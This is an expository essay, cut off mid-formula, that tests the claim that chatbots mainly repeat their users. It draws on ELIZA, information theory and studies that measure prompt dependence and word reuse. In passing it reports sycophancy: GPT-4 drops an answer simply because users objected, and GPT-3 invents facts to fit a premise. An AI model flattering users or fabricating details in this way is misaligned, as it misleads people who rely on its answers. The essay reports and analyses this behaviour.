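# Do language models mainly repeat what the user said? Restatement, added content and the information in a chat reply

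## The claim that chatbots repeat their users

Many people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini complain that the replies restate their own messages in better prose. Suppose a bakery owner writes that the Saturday queue is too long, that people give up and leave, and that the single till is probably to blame, and then asks whether to buy a second one. The chatbot replies: "It sounds as though long Saturday queues are costing you customers, and your single till may be creating a bottleneck. A second till could ease the congestion and help you keep the people who now walk away." The reply is polite and fluent, but it adds nothing to what the owner typed.

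The reflection claim, a generalisation from such cases, is that replies consist mainly of the user's own material and therefore carry little information. In this claim, the prompt is everything the user gives the model before a reply, including the question, instructions, pasted text and earlier turns of the conversation. A restatement is a part of the reply that repeats what the prompt said, in the same or other words. Added content is anything in the reply that the prompt neither states nor makes obvious to the user, whether true or false.

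Published examples of this repetition are easy to find. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article on meaning and understanding in language models, prints a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4 that begins "Your proposition regarding" and then restates the user's proposition that models follow the rules of Universal Grammar because the human text they learn from follows them. The next paragraphs, each under its own heading, repeat the idea.

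### How a chat model produces a reply

A chat model is a large language model with extra training for conversation. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. After pretraining, the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. People then judge sample replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Agüera y Arcas (2022), a researcher at Google, described an early version of this training for Google's conversational model LaMDA. It used a few thousand sample turns labelled for qualities such as sensibleness and specificity. For a question about a favourite island, a reply that named Hawaii received positive feedback, while "I don't know" received negative feedback because it is sensible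 but not specific.

After training, the model produces a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes in the prompt, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ … yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

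The prompt appears in every factor, so the user's words can affect every word of the reply. But each probability also depends on the parameters, which hold whatever the model retained from training, and many current models search the web or run code before they reply. The procedure alone doesn't show how much of a given reply comes from the user and how much from elsewhere, so that has to be measured.

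### ELIZA

The first well-known chatbot did mainly repeat its users, as its code showed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had no store of facts about the world. It worked from a script that listed keywords, each with patterns for taking a sentence apart and templates for assembling a new one. The largest dictionary he had tried contained about fifty keywords. His most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged therapists to reflect a client's statements back.

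Weizenbaum traced what happens to the sentence "You are very helpful":

1. ELIZA scans the sentence, finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I". The text is now "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first pattern on the list for that keyword, which fits only sentences containing "I remind you of". The match fails.
3. It tries the next pattern, which accepts any words, then "I are", then any words. This one fits, and it divides the text into four parts: an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
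4. It takes the first template that goes with the pattern, "What makes you think I am", and attaches the fourth part.
5. It prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

When the same pattern matched again, ELIZA used the next template ("Does it please you to believe I am"), so the repetition took longer to notice. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or brought back something the user had typed earlier. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, eleven of ELIZA's fifteen replies contain some of the user's words. The other four are phrases like "In what way", which would suit many remarks.

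Anyone can now check how ELIZA behaved, because Lane, Hay and colleagues restored the program from a printout found in Weizenbaum's archive in 2021. It was holding conversations again in December 2024 (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

Users nevertheless found ELIZA perceptive. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* (2026), the science writer James Gleick retells the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew how the program worked and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum explained that the therapist's role excuses ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The patient credits the listener with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024)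 argues that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's output, not a chatbot, and that he chose a setting in which the user supplied nearly all the content.

The reflection claim is therefore close to true of ELIZA, and people who make it about current models often have ELIZA in mind. Gleick makes the comparison himself, likening the biologist Richard Dawkins to the secretary. Dawkins had asked Claude what it is like to be Claude, and the reply mentioned Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who wrote a famous paper on what it is like to be a bat. ELIZA could not have produced Nagel's name, since it was in neither the question nor the script. The name may not have told Dawkins anything new, though, because he knows the literature on consciousness and his question echoed Nagel's title.

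### Sejnowski's mirror

In 2022 Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, proposed a broader version of the idea in the paper "Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test". Three interviews with large language models had led to very different conclusions about whether such models understand anything, and Sejnowski suggested that differences between the interviewers might explain why. A model's apparent intelligence may reflect the intelligence of the person asking the questions.

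Sejnowski's title reverses Alan Turing's test, in which a human judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that three current systems passed the ordinary version with suitable instructions, as participants could not pick out the human more often than chance. In Sejnowski's reversed version, the machine's replies reveal something about the person.

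The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) describes Sejnowski's main observations. When he talked to ChatGPT, it seemed to him that another neuroscientist was talking back. In his other example, GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT descends, was asked "What's the world record for walking across the English Channel?" and answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. If the user first told GPT-3 to reply "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it gave that reply to the same question. Sejnowski concluded that the coherence of the reply depends on the coherence of the question and on how the user has prepared the model for it.

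*Interview with a squirrel*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, makes a similar point with sillier premises. Its writer introduced GPT-3 as a squirrel, then as a tyrannosaurus, then as the Chicago River, and the model accepted the premise each time. But neither these interviews nor the Channel example quite fits the claim that chatbots repeat their users, because GPT-3 repeated the premise and added details of its own. It gave a time for walking across the Channel, and as the Chicago River it said that a team of researchers at the University of Illinois had created it. Both details are added content, even though they are invented.

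Sejnowski offered the mirror as a hypothesis, and three interviews could hardly have established it, because the questions and the models differed as well as the interviewers. Cherkassky and Lee (2024), in *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition*, later described a general tendency for more intelligent questions to get smarter replies, but they did not measure it.

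Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the prompts and the replies in a large sample of conversations. The consumer part of the sample consisted of one million conversations on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026). The estimates for prompts and replies tend to match, and the news site The Decoder reports a correlation above 0.92 across countries. That is very high, but it is based on national averages, which smooth out the differences between individual conversations. Subject matter probably also accounts for some of the correlation, since a question about enzyme kinetics calls for a technical answer whoever asks it.

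*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) scored prompts for theory of mind, the ability to take account of what someone else knows and intends. Users whose prompts scored higher got better replies, and the same user also got better replies on questions where their prompt scored above their own average. The second result is more informative because a person's intelligence does not change much from one question to the next. It suggests that the model responds more to the quality of the prompt than to the person writing it. Some qualities of a prompt hardly carry over to the reply, however. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary got more proficient replies, but clumsy prompts did not systematically lead to replies with more grammatical errors.

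These findings support a modest form of Sejnowski's hypothesis, in which better prompts get better replies, but they give little support to the reflection claim. A reference librarian also gives better help when a visitor asks a clear question, and much of that help is information the visitor did not have. Similarly, a reply can closely match the user's level of education and still contain many facts new to them.

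### The argument in three steps

Written out, the reflection claim is an argument:

1. A chat model's reply consists largely of the user's own material.
2. Restating that material tells the user nothing.
3. So the reply carries little signal.

Whether chatbots mainly repeat their users is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the request. A user who pastes in a letter and asks for a shorter version gets their own material back, as requested. But if a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the answer has to include a number they didn't supply.

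The second step assumes that users know what is in their own prompts. A tenant who pastes in an unread forty-page lease can learn a great deal from a faithful summary, even though the summary only restates the lease. The step also considers only the user. People who receive machine-written text from someone else have a similar complaint, as in the essay "I'd rather read the prompt", and they may not know what the sender typed.

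Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. "Largely" describes how much of the text is restatement, but information need not be spread evenly over a text. A chatbot might restate the baker's queue problem in nine sentences and then, in the tenth, suggest that customers order and pay by phone the night before. If the baker had not thought of that, the reply was worth reading.

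### Wording, opinion and content

The phrase "the user's own material" is ambiguous in another way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier research that people mirror one another's speech, values and desires. A chat model can likewise reuse the user's wording, endorse the user's opinion or repeat the user's content. The reply to the baker did all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but other replies to the same prompt would do only some of them.

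One reply to a baker reads, "A second till probably won't shorten the Saturday queue. People are more likely to be waiting for their coffee than waiting to pay. Time ten orders before you buy one." The reply repeats much of the baker's vocabulary, but it disagrees with the baker's diagnosis and proposes a test that the prompt did not mention.

A different reply might read: "Yes. In the textbook model of a waiting line, with random arrivals and service times, if one server is busy 90 per cent of the time, customers wait on average nine times as long as it takes to serve one of them. With two servers, the average wait falls to about a quarter of one service time." This reply repeats the baker's opinion that the plan is good, but the wording and figures are new. Such agreement is harmless when the user is right. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model sides with users even when this makes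 its answers less accurate.

Finally, the model might reply with a note in the third person: "Some weekend shoppers abandon the line before reaching the counter. The proprietor attributes this to having one cash register and is considering another." The note uses almost none of the baker's words and contains no opinion on the purchase, but it only restates the content of the baker's message, so the baker learns nothing new.

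Chatbots often repeat a user's opinion and the content of the user's message in the same reply. Cherkassky and Lee asked GPT-4 whether a US president can replace the leader of another country. The reply listed several means of influence, including military intervention in extreme cases. When they objected that intervention contradicts international law, GPT-4 replied in two sentences that its first answer was incorrect and gave their objection as the reason.

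Only the repetition of content bears directly on the second step of the argument, and it is the hardest of the three to detect by comparing texts. A count of shared words would rate the reply about coffee as more of a copy than the note about the proprietor, even though the baker could act on the reply and already knew everything in the note.

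## What it means for a reply to add information

Counting shared words does not work for the replies to the baker because it does not measure what the baker could learn from them. Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. A message is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities the reader had left open.

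The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) borrows an example from the logician Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. Before anyone answers, the waiter knows of two possible arrangements. The answer rules one out, so the waiter can put down the espresso without asking again.

### Surprisal

The surprisal of a message is the negative logarithm of its probability:

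surprisal = −log₂ P

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A message with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one that was certain has none. If the waiter thought both arrangements equally likely, the customer's answer carried 1 bit.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of a reply is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, its surprisal is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 bits, and more than half of that comes from the last token. A long, predictable opening can therefore contribute less surprisal than one unexpected name.

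Surprisal depends on who is making the prediction. After the words "The capital of Burkina Faso is", the name Ouagadougou has almost no surprisal for someone who knows West Africa. For someone choosing among a thousand equally plausible town names, it has about 10 bits. Researchers who calculate the surprisal of chat replies usually take the probabilities from a language model, and a reply that is improbable under the model may not be surprising to the user.

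A surprising message may also be false. Few people could have predicted the time GPT-3 gave for walking across the English Channel, but it described no real event. In the 1950s, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel built a theory in which, likewise, the less probable a sentence is, the more information it carries. In the extreme case, a sentence that contradicts itself carries the most information of all, because it rules out every possibility. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) recounts that Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and remarked that such a sentence is "too informative to be true".

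### Mutual information

To find out whether a message tells anyone about a particular fact, we need a quantity that connects the two. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z;Y) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y)

Here Z is the fact and Y is the message. H(Z), the entropy of Z, is the average surprisal of the possible answers. H(Z|Y) is the average surprisal that remains after someone receives the message.

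Suppose the baker's queue has one of two causes, slow coffee or a slow till, and the baker considers them equally likely. The baker's uncertainty is then 1 bit. A consultant who always names the right cause removes all of it. If the consultant is right nine times out of ten, whichever the cause, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. If the consultant is right only three times out of four, it provides about 0.19 bits, and if the consultant chooses by tossing a coin, it provides none.

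The baker could not have predicted any of these verdicts, so each has a surprisal of 1 bit, including the one decided by a coin flip. Chat models also usually select their tokens partly at random, which makes a reply harder to predict but doesn't add information about the world.

### The data-processing inequality

One theorem of information theory seems to support the reflection claim directly. Suppose that a fact Z affects the reply Y only through the prompt X. The data-processing inequality then states that

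I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X)

The reply cannot carry more information about Z than the prompt did, however good the model is. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this limit applies to any processing, whether or not it involves chance.

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the prompt and the reply together reveal about Z, depending on which of them comes first:

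I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

The term I(Z;Y|X) is how much someone who already has the prompt learns about Z from the reply. It is zero because we assumed that Z affects the reply only through the prompt. The last term cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) is at most I(Z;X).

This limit matters for facts that only the user knows. Suppose the baker has decided to close on one of the four Saturdays in a month and has told nobody which. If all four are equally likely, the date carries 2 bits of information. A prompt that only narrows the date to the first two Saturdays carries 1 bit, and no reply to that prompt can carry more. A reply that named the second Saturday would be a guess with an even chance of being right.

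The model's general knowledge doesn't help here, since nothing in its training data depended on the baker's decision. But a tool might help if it lets the model open the baker's calendar or search a web page where the bakery has announced its closing days. The date can then reach the reply without passing through the prompt, so the assumption behind the theorem no longer holds.

The assumption usually fails for facts about the world. For example, the user would type the same question about ethanol's boiling point whether it was 60 °C or 90 °C, so the prompt carries no information about the answer. (The boiling point is a constant, so any probabilities here describe the user's uncertainty about it.) If the inequality applied, no reply could carry any information about the answer either. Yet a chat model can correctly reply that ethanol boils at about 78 °C, because text containing that figure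 shaped its parameters during training.

The correct limit for a chat model has to include every input. If W stands for the parameters, or weights, and T for whatever the model's tools return, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z; X, W, T)

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the theorem in a similar form, with background information and observations as separate inputs. A model still cannot report a fact that has left no trace in its training data, the prompt or its tools, but this limit is far higher than the one the prompt alone would set.

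Many requests combine private facts with public knowledge. When a user describes a rash and asks what it might be, their illness affects the reply only through the description. If we measure information using the true frequencies of illnesses and symptoms, the reply cannot contain more information about the illness than the description does. The user may still learn a lot, because they don't know those frequencies and the model supplies the medical knowledge they need to interpret their own description.

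### How a derivation can inform someone who has the premises

The user with the rash lacks medical knowledge. A more puzzling case is the user who has every fact needed for an answer and only has to work it out. Philosophers have long argued about whether working something out can produce new information. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka called this problem a "scandal of deduction", a phrase D'Agostino and Floridi reuse in their title.

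If information is what rules out possibilities, a conclusion that follows from its premises adds none. *The Stories of Logic and Information* (van Benthem and Martinez, 2007) gives a small example. Two statements, A and B, can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. The premise "A or B" removes the combination in which both are false. The premise "not A" then removes two more, leaving only the one in which A is false and B is true. If the four combinations start out equally likely, the first premise provides 0.42 bits and the second 1.58. The conclusion that B is true removes no further combination, so it provides 0 bits.

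If a statement's information is measured by the cases it excludes, the conclusion of a valid argument adds none to the premises, however long the argument is. The conclusion is true whenever the premises are true, so it cannot exclude a case that they left open. By this measure, nobody who accepts the axioms of geometry learns anything from Pythagoras' theorem. Hintikka imagined a clever first-year student asking what the point of logic and mathematics would then be.

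Van Benthem and Martinez also show a miniature sudoku, a three-by-three grid with a 1 in the top left corner and a 2 at the end of the middle row. Without the clues, there are twelve ways to fill the grid so that each row and column contains 1, 2 and 3. The two clues rule out eleven of them, so they already carry all 3.6 bits needed to identify the solution. Yet each number the solver writes in the seven empty squares seems to reveal a little more. Van Benthem and Martinez call this kind of progress "elucidation" to distinguish it from learning new facts.

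D'Agostino and Floridi review several attempts to explain the puzzle away. In 1945 Carl Hempel argued that a theorem contains nothing objectively new but can be "psychologically new", because people don't notice everything that follows from their premises. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that with a good enough notation, anyone could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. One such notation is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false.

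The difficulty with Wittgenstein's answer is that it can credit people with information they have no practical way of extracting. The number of rows in the table doubles with each additional simple statement, so an argument about sixty of them would need more than a billion billion rows. In first-order logic, which adds words such as "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can decide for every argument whether the conclusion follows.

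Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information covers everything the premises imply. Deduction never increases it, and no general method can calculate it. Surface information is what a reasoner can calculate, and some deductions increase it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no argument in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not", increases surface information. The argument about sixty statements belongs to propositional logic, so it adds none either.

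D'Agostino and Floridi measure the depth of an argument by the temporary assumptions it requires. Suppose a tenant remembers that their lease began in either March or April, and the deadline for giving notice has passed in both cases. To work out that it has passed, the tenant first assumes that the lease began in March and follows the consequences, then does the same for April. The tenant doesn't know which assumption is true. The more deeply a reasoner has to nest such assumptions, the more computation the argument takes and the more informative its conclusion is in D'Agostino and Floridi's sense.

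Computer scientists have developed a measure that builds the observer's limits into the definition. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) begin with a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to carry out. They then compare how well the best of those methods predicts Z with and without the evidence X:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X)

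H_V(Z) is the lowest average surprisal that any method in V can achieve without the evidence, and H_V(Z|X) is the lowest with it. The difference between the two is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, but it can be much smaller if V contains only what a person could do in a few minutes.

Their main example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader who can't decrypt them gets almost no usable information. Once someone else does, that reader can learn the plans, even though decryption adds no new facts.

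Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, argues that processing only makes existing information easier to use, so it doesn't violate the inequality. Both papers accept that a limited reader can learn more from the processed version than from the original, so they disagree mostly about wording.

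Chat replies often tell users something they didn't know by working it out from information already in the prompt. A user pastes in a column of expenses and gets the total, or pastes in a program and learns which line makes it crash. Proofs that models have found from known axioms are a more dramatic example.

Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can add information for an observer with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess and became better than any human player by playing against itself, without studying a single human game. The rules and the learning procedure both have short descriptions, so standard information theory implies that the trained program contains almost no information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues reject that conclusion because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could repeat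 the training.

They also found that computation can produce output from which an observer learns nothing. In one experiment they took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and applied a simple rule 48 times to get a final row. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under one rule the models soon predicted almost everything, and under another the result looked random and the models made no progress. Under a third rule the models kept improving with more training, because the rows contained complicated patterns that they could gradually learn. So a reply that took a great deal of computing is informative only if it also contains something the reader can use.

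### Measuring how much of a text depends on the prompt

These ideas suggest that a single number might measure how much of a reply comes from the user. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) proposed such a measure in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. Their motivation was practical, since universities and copyright offices increasingly receive texts that people have produced with AI and want to know how much the person contributed.

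Their measure, φ, compares the surprisal of a text y with and without the prompt x:

φ = I(x;y) / I(y), where I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x)

I(y) is the surprisal a language model assigns to the reply without the prompt, and I(y|x) is the surprisal the same model assigns to it given the prompt. We can call φ the prompt share, since it is the fraction of the reply's surprisal that disappears when the model is given the prompt. If a reply has 100 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the prompt accounts for 60 of the 100 bits, and φ is 0.6.

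Xie and colleagues call I(x;y) mutual information, but they calculate it for a single prompt and a single text, while mutual information usually means an average over all possible pairs. Unlike the average, the value for a single pair can be negative, which happens when the prompt makes the text less likely. Partly for this reason, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) prefer the name "normalized contextual predictability" in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*.

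To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 examples each of news articles, poems, and abstracts of scientific papers and patents. They then had language models produce new versions from four kinds of prompt:

- the complete original text, with a request to polish it
- a summary of the text
- its title
- its subject, in two to four words (except for the poems, whose titles were already short)

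For the news articles, this shrank the material in the prompt from an average of 533 words to 78, then 9, then 4. The prompt share generally fell as the material shrank. It also fell when Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same title, as expected if the model has to supply the rest.

The measure, φ, also agreed with human judgement. Three annotators judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had the higher human contribution, where each example was a prompt and the resulting text. The majority view matched the ranking by φ in 95.93 per cent of pairs.

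This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Xie and colleagues excluded the closest cases by including only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Most of the remaining disagreements occurred where the gap was below 0.2. They also told the annotators to judge human contribution as the share of the text's information that the human input provided, which is close to the definition of φ. The result is good evidence that φ usually puts clearly different cases in the right order, but it doesn't show that a score of 60 per cent corresponds to a 60 per cent human contribution.

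Xie and colleagues also applied the measure to 500 requests for editing or rewriting and 2,000 requests for help with creative writing from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The editing requests generally had higher scores. In the paper's two printed examples, an editing request has a prompt share of 92.86 per cent and a creative writing request has a prompt share of 16.14 per cent. These scores are for individual replies, so we can't infer from them what a typical chat reply would score.

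Later researchers have criticised both parts of the calculation. In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) object to the starting point, a model given no prompt. Even the vaguest real request names a task. An instruction to write a news article makes typical news phrases much more likely, so the calculation credits the user for those phrases even though the user contributed no news.

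Sharma and colleagues compare a text with what a model would write from the task description alone. They break the text into separate points, have a model rebuild it from fewer and fewer of them, and count how many they must remove before the rebuilt text is no more surprising than the model's own version. A text scores highly if it makes many points that the model would not have produced. This is closer to a measure of content, because two texts that make the same points in different words should get similar scores.

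Amin and colleagues tested the effect of meaningless but unusual material in a prompt by asking models to write articles that included a few random codes from it. A random code has very high surprisal without the prompt and almost none when the model can copy it, so the codes had a large effect on φ. For one model, the average φ for the same articles was 85 per cent when calculated with the full prompt and 15 per cent when the codes were left out.

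The measure gives most weight to whatever is hardest to predict, whether or not it matters to the reader. Xie and colleagues warn against treating informational contribution as creativity or originality. But for the reflection claim, it matters more whether a high prompt share means that a reply repeats the user.

### The prompt share of a correct answer

Suppose a user asks "What is 17 × 23?" and the model replies "391". Without the prompt, a model would have little reason to expect that number, so let its surprisal be 20 bits. Given the question, a model that can multiply is almost certain of the answer, and the surprisal falls to perhaps 0.01 bits. The prompt share is then

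φ = (20 − 0.01) / 20 = 0.9995

or just over 99.9 per cent. Going by the name "human contribution", the user supplied practically the whole reply. But the user didn't know the answer, and the reply told them.

Measured against the user's own uncertainty, the information in the answer depends on what the user already knows. Someone who sees that 17 × 23 is roughly 20 × 20 might consider every whole number from 300 to 499 equally likely, so the answer would give them 7.6 bits. A user who also notices that 7 × 3 ends in a 1 has only twenty candidates left, and the answer gives them 4.3 bits. If the user works out the product before reading the reply, the answer gives them 0 bits. The prompt, the reply and φ are the same in all three cases.

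As with arithmetic, a model that knows the boiling point of ethanol well would give it a prompt share close to 100 per cent. The question contains no information about the boiling point, but it selects which of the many facts in the model's parameters the model produces. Both I(y) and I(y|x) are calculated with those parameters, so a fact the model knows well adds almost nothing to I(y|x), the surprisal that remains after the question. The calculation therefore attributes almost all of the answer to the prompt, although the number came from the training data.

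A restatement can also be mistaken for added information, because its prompt share can be lower than an answer's if there are many ways to phrase it. If the model could have chosen any of a thousand equally likely paraphrases, the one it chose has about 10 bits of surprisal, even for someone who has read the prompt and already knows everything in the reply. Xie and colleagues found that the prompt share generally falls when they raise a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. More randomness makes a reply depend less on its prompt, but it doesn't by itself tell the user anything new.

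The following examples use invented but plausible figures, in bits, to show how little the prompt share reveals about what a user learns.

| Prompt | Reply | Surprisal alone | Surprisal given the prompt | Prompt share | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 23? | "391" | 20 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | The answer |
| What is 17 × 23? | "You would like to know the product of 17 and 23." | 40 | 5 | 88% | Nothing |
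| The baker's question about a second till | "Let customers order and pay by phone the night before." | 80 | 50 | 38% | A new idea, unless the baker has already had it |
| Give me a random four-digit number. | "7302" | 20 | 13 | 35% | Nothing about the world |

The prompt share measures how strongly a reply depends on its prompt. Restatements depend on the prompt, but so do correct answers, since a reply that didn't depend on the question would rarely answer it. The average prompt share across millions of conversations, whether high or low, would therefore neither confirm nor refute the reflection claim.

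A direct test would use the user's probabilities instead of the model's and measure how much the reply changed what the user expected to be true. Nobody records those probabilities, so to separate added content from restatement, researchers have to classify each claim in a reply as one or the other.

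## How much of a reply's wording and style comes from the user

A reader has to understand both the prompt and the reply to sort the reply's claims into added content and restatement. Wording is much easier to study, because a program can count the words that prompts and replies share across thousands of conversations. These counts test the most literal form of the complaint, that chatbots give users their own words back, but they can't show whether a reply is informative.

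A count of shared words means little without something to compare it with, since people also repeat one another. Someone who hears that the quarterly report is late will probably use the word "report" in their answer. Over a longer conversation, people pick up each other's phrasing and sentence patterns, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this shift towards the other speaker's words or style "convergence". The question is whether models converge more than a person would in the same position.

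### Replacing one speaker with a model

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) put models in that position in *Do language models accommodate their users?* They started with 2,707 two-person conversations, taken from everyday dialogues written by learners of English, film scripts, and interviews on the American radio network NPR. A model read at least the first five turns and wrote the sixth. It then wrote that speaker's later turns, while the other speaker's lines stayed as they were. In one dialogue, a guest orders breakfast for the next morning and the other speaker asks when to bring it. The original answer begins "About seven thirty", and one model wrote "At 7:30 AM."

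The sixteen models came from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Eight were only pretrained, and the other eight were versions of the same models that had also been instruction-tuned, the kind of extra training that chat models get.

To measure the reuse of words, Blevins and colleagues calculated the "token novelty" of each turn, the share of its different words that the previous speaker had not just used. If A is the set of different words in the new turn and B is the set in the turn before it, then

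novelty = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A|

where |A ∩ B| is the number of words the two turns share. For example, if the previous speaker asks "When shall I bring it here?" and the answer is "Please bring it at seven", two of the answer's five words are repeats, so its novelty is 3/5. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the "1 −" and so gives the overlap, 2/5. The published scores must be novelty, however, because lines picked at random from other conversations score higher than real answers do.

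Those random lines are a useful baseline because any two pieces of English are likely to share words such as "the" and "you". To make the novelty scores easier to read, the table converts them back to overlap, the percentage of distinct words in a turn that also appear in the turn before it. It covers the largest model in each family.

| Source of the turn | Everyday dialogues | Film scripts | Radio interviews |
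|---|---|---|---|
| Random line from another conversation | 21 | 21 | 41 |
| Original human speaker | 24 | 24 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained only | 32 | 32 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 27 | 30 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained only | 31 | 34 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 24 | 28 | 32 |

Blevins and colleagues tested 48 settings, each pairing one model with one collection. In 38 of them (79.2 per cent), the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human speaker had. This count does not show how large the differences were. In the everyday dialogues, the instruction-tuned Llama model repeated 27 of every 100 different words and the human speaker repeated 24, a difference few readers would notice.

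The 79.2 per cent figure also combines two groups of models that behaved differently. All eight pretrained models reused more words than people did in all three collections. The instruction-tuned models, the kind people chat with, did so in only 14 of 24 settings, and in the radio interviews seven of the eight reused fewer words than the human speakers.

Names were the exception in the everyday dialogues and the film scripts, where every instruction-tuned model repeated proper nouns from the previous turn more than people did. In the everyday dialogues, the average overlap in proper nouns was 1.5 per cent for people and 6.7 per cent for the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model. In the radio interviews, where names come up far more often, the figures were 26 per cent for people and 16 per cent for the same model. Models repeated proper nouns significantly more than people did in 35.4 per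 cent of the 48 settings.

Blevins and colleagues also compared function words, the small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions that linguists often use as a sign of style. Pretrained models scored higher than people on matching the previous speaker's use of quantifiers, words like "some" and "many", but a model can score well on this measure without imitating the previous speaker. Two turns that both lack quantifiers count as a match, and most turns contain none. The largest pretrained Llama model used few quantifiers whether or not the previous speaker had used one.

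A big advantage of the experiment is that a person and a model answered the same line. However, the models were continuing someone else's dialogue, not responding to requests such as explaining a tax rule or rewriting a cover letter. Blevins and colleagues also cut the models' turns off at 40 tokens.

### Nouns in real ChatGPT conversations

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studies real requests from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations from which Xie and colleagues took their editing and creative writing requests. The study covers eight languages, with 5,000 conversations in English. It compares these with conversations between people, using the same everyday dialogues as before and online chats in which volunteers help users of the Ubuntu operating system with technical problems.

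The convergence score for a noun compares two probabilities:

score = P(reply contains the noun | message contains it) − P(reply contains the noun)

If ChatGPT uses the word "story" in 6 per cent of all its replies, but in 50 per cent of its replies to messages that contain "story", the score for that word is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44. The score would be zero if the user's choice of words made no difference. Blevins averaged the scores for the 100 most common nouns in each collection. The same formula can measure how ChatGPT's reply affects the wording of the user's next message.

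ChatGPT's average score in English was .442, meaning that when a user's message contained one of these nouns, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to include it in the reply. Users scored .141 when they answered ChatGPT, close to the .103 to .132 that people scored with each other. ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages, with its scores ranging from .360 in Turkish to .590 in Chinese.

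The threefold difference is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because ChatGPT's replies also differ from human turns in length. The score depends heavily on length because it only records whether a noun appears at all. Blevins's totals give an average of about 430 tokens per exchange (a message and its reply) in the English ChatGPT conversations, compared with about 28 in the everyday dialogues and 40 in the technical support chats.

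A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a writer who uses the word "story" only when the message they are answering contains it, and then makes it about one word in every hundred. Suppose also that 5 per cent of messages contain "story". If every word of the answer has the same 1 per cent chance of being "story", the chance that an answer of n words includes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The writer's overall rate is a twentieth of that, so the score is

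0.95 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

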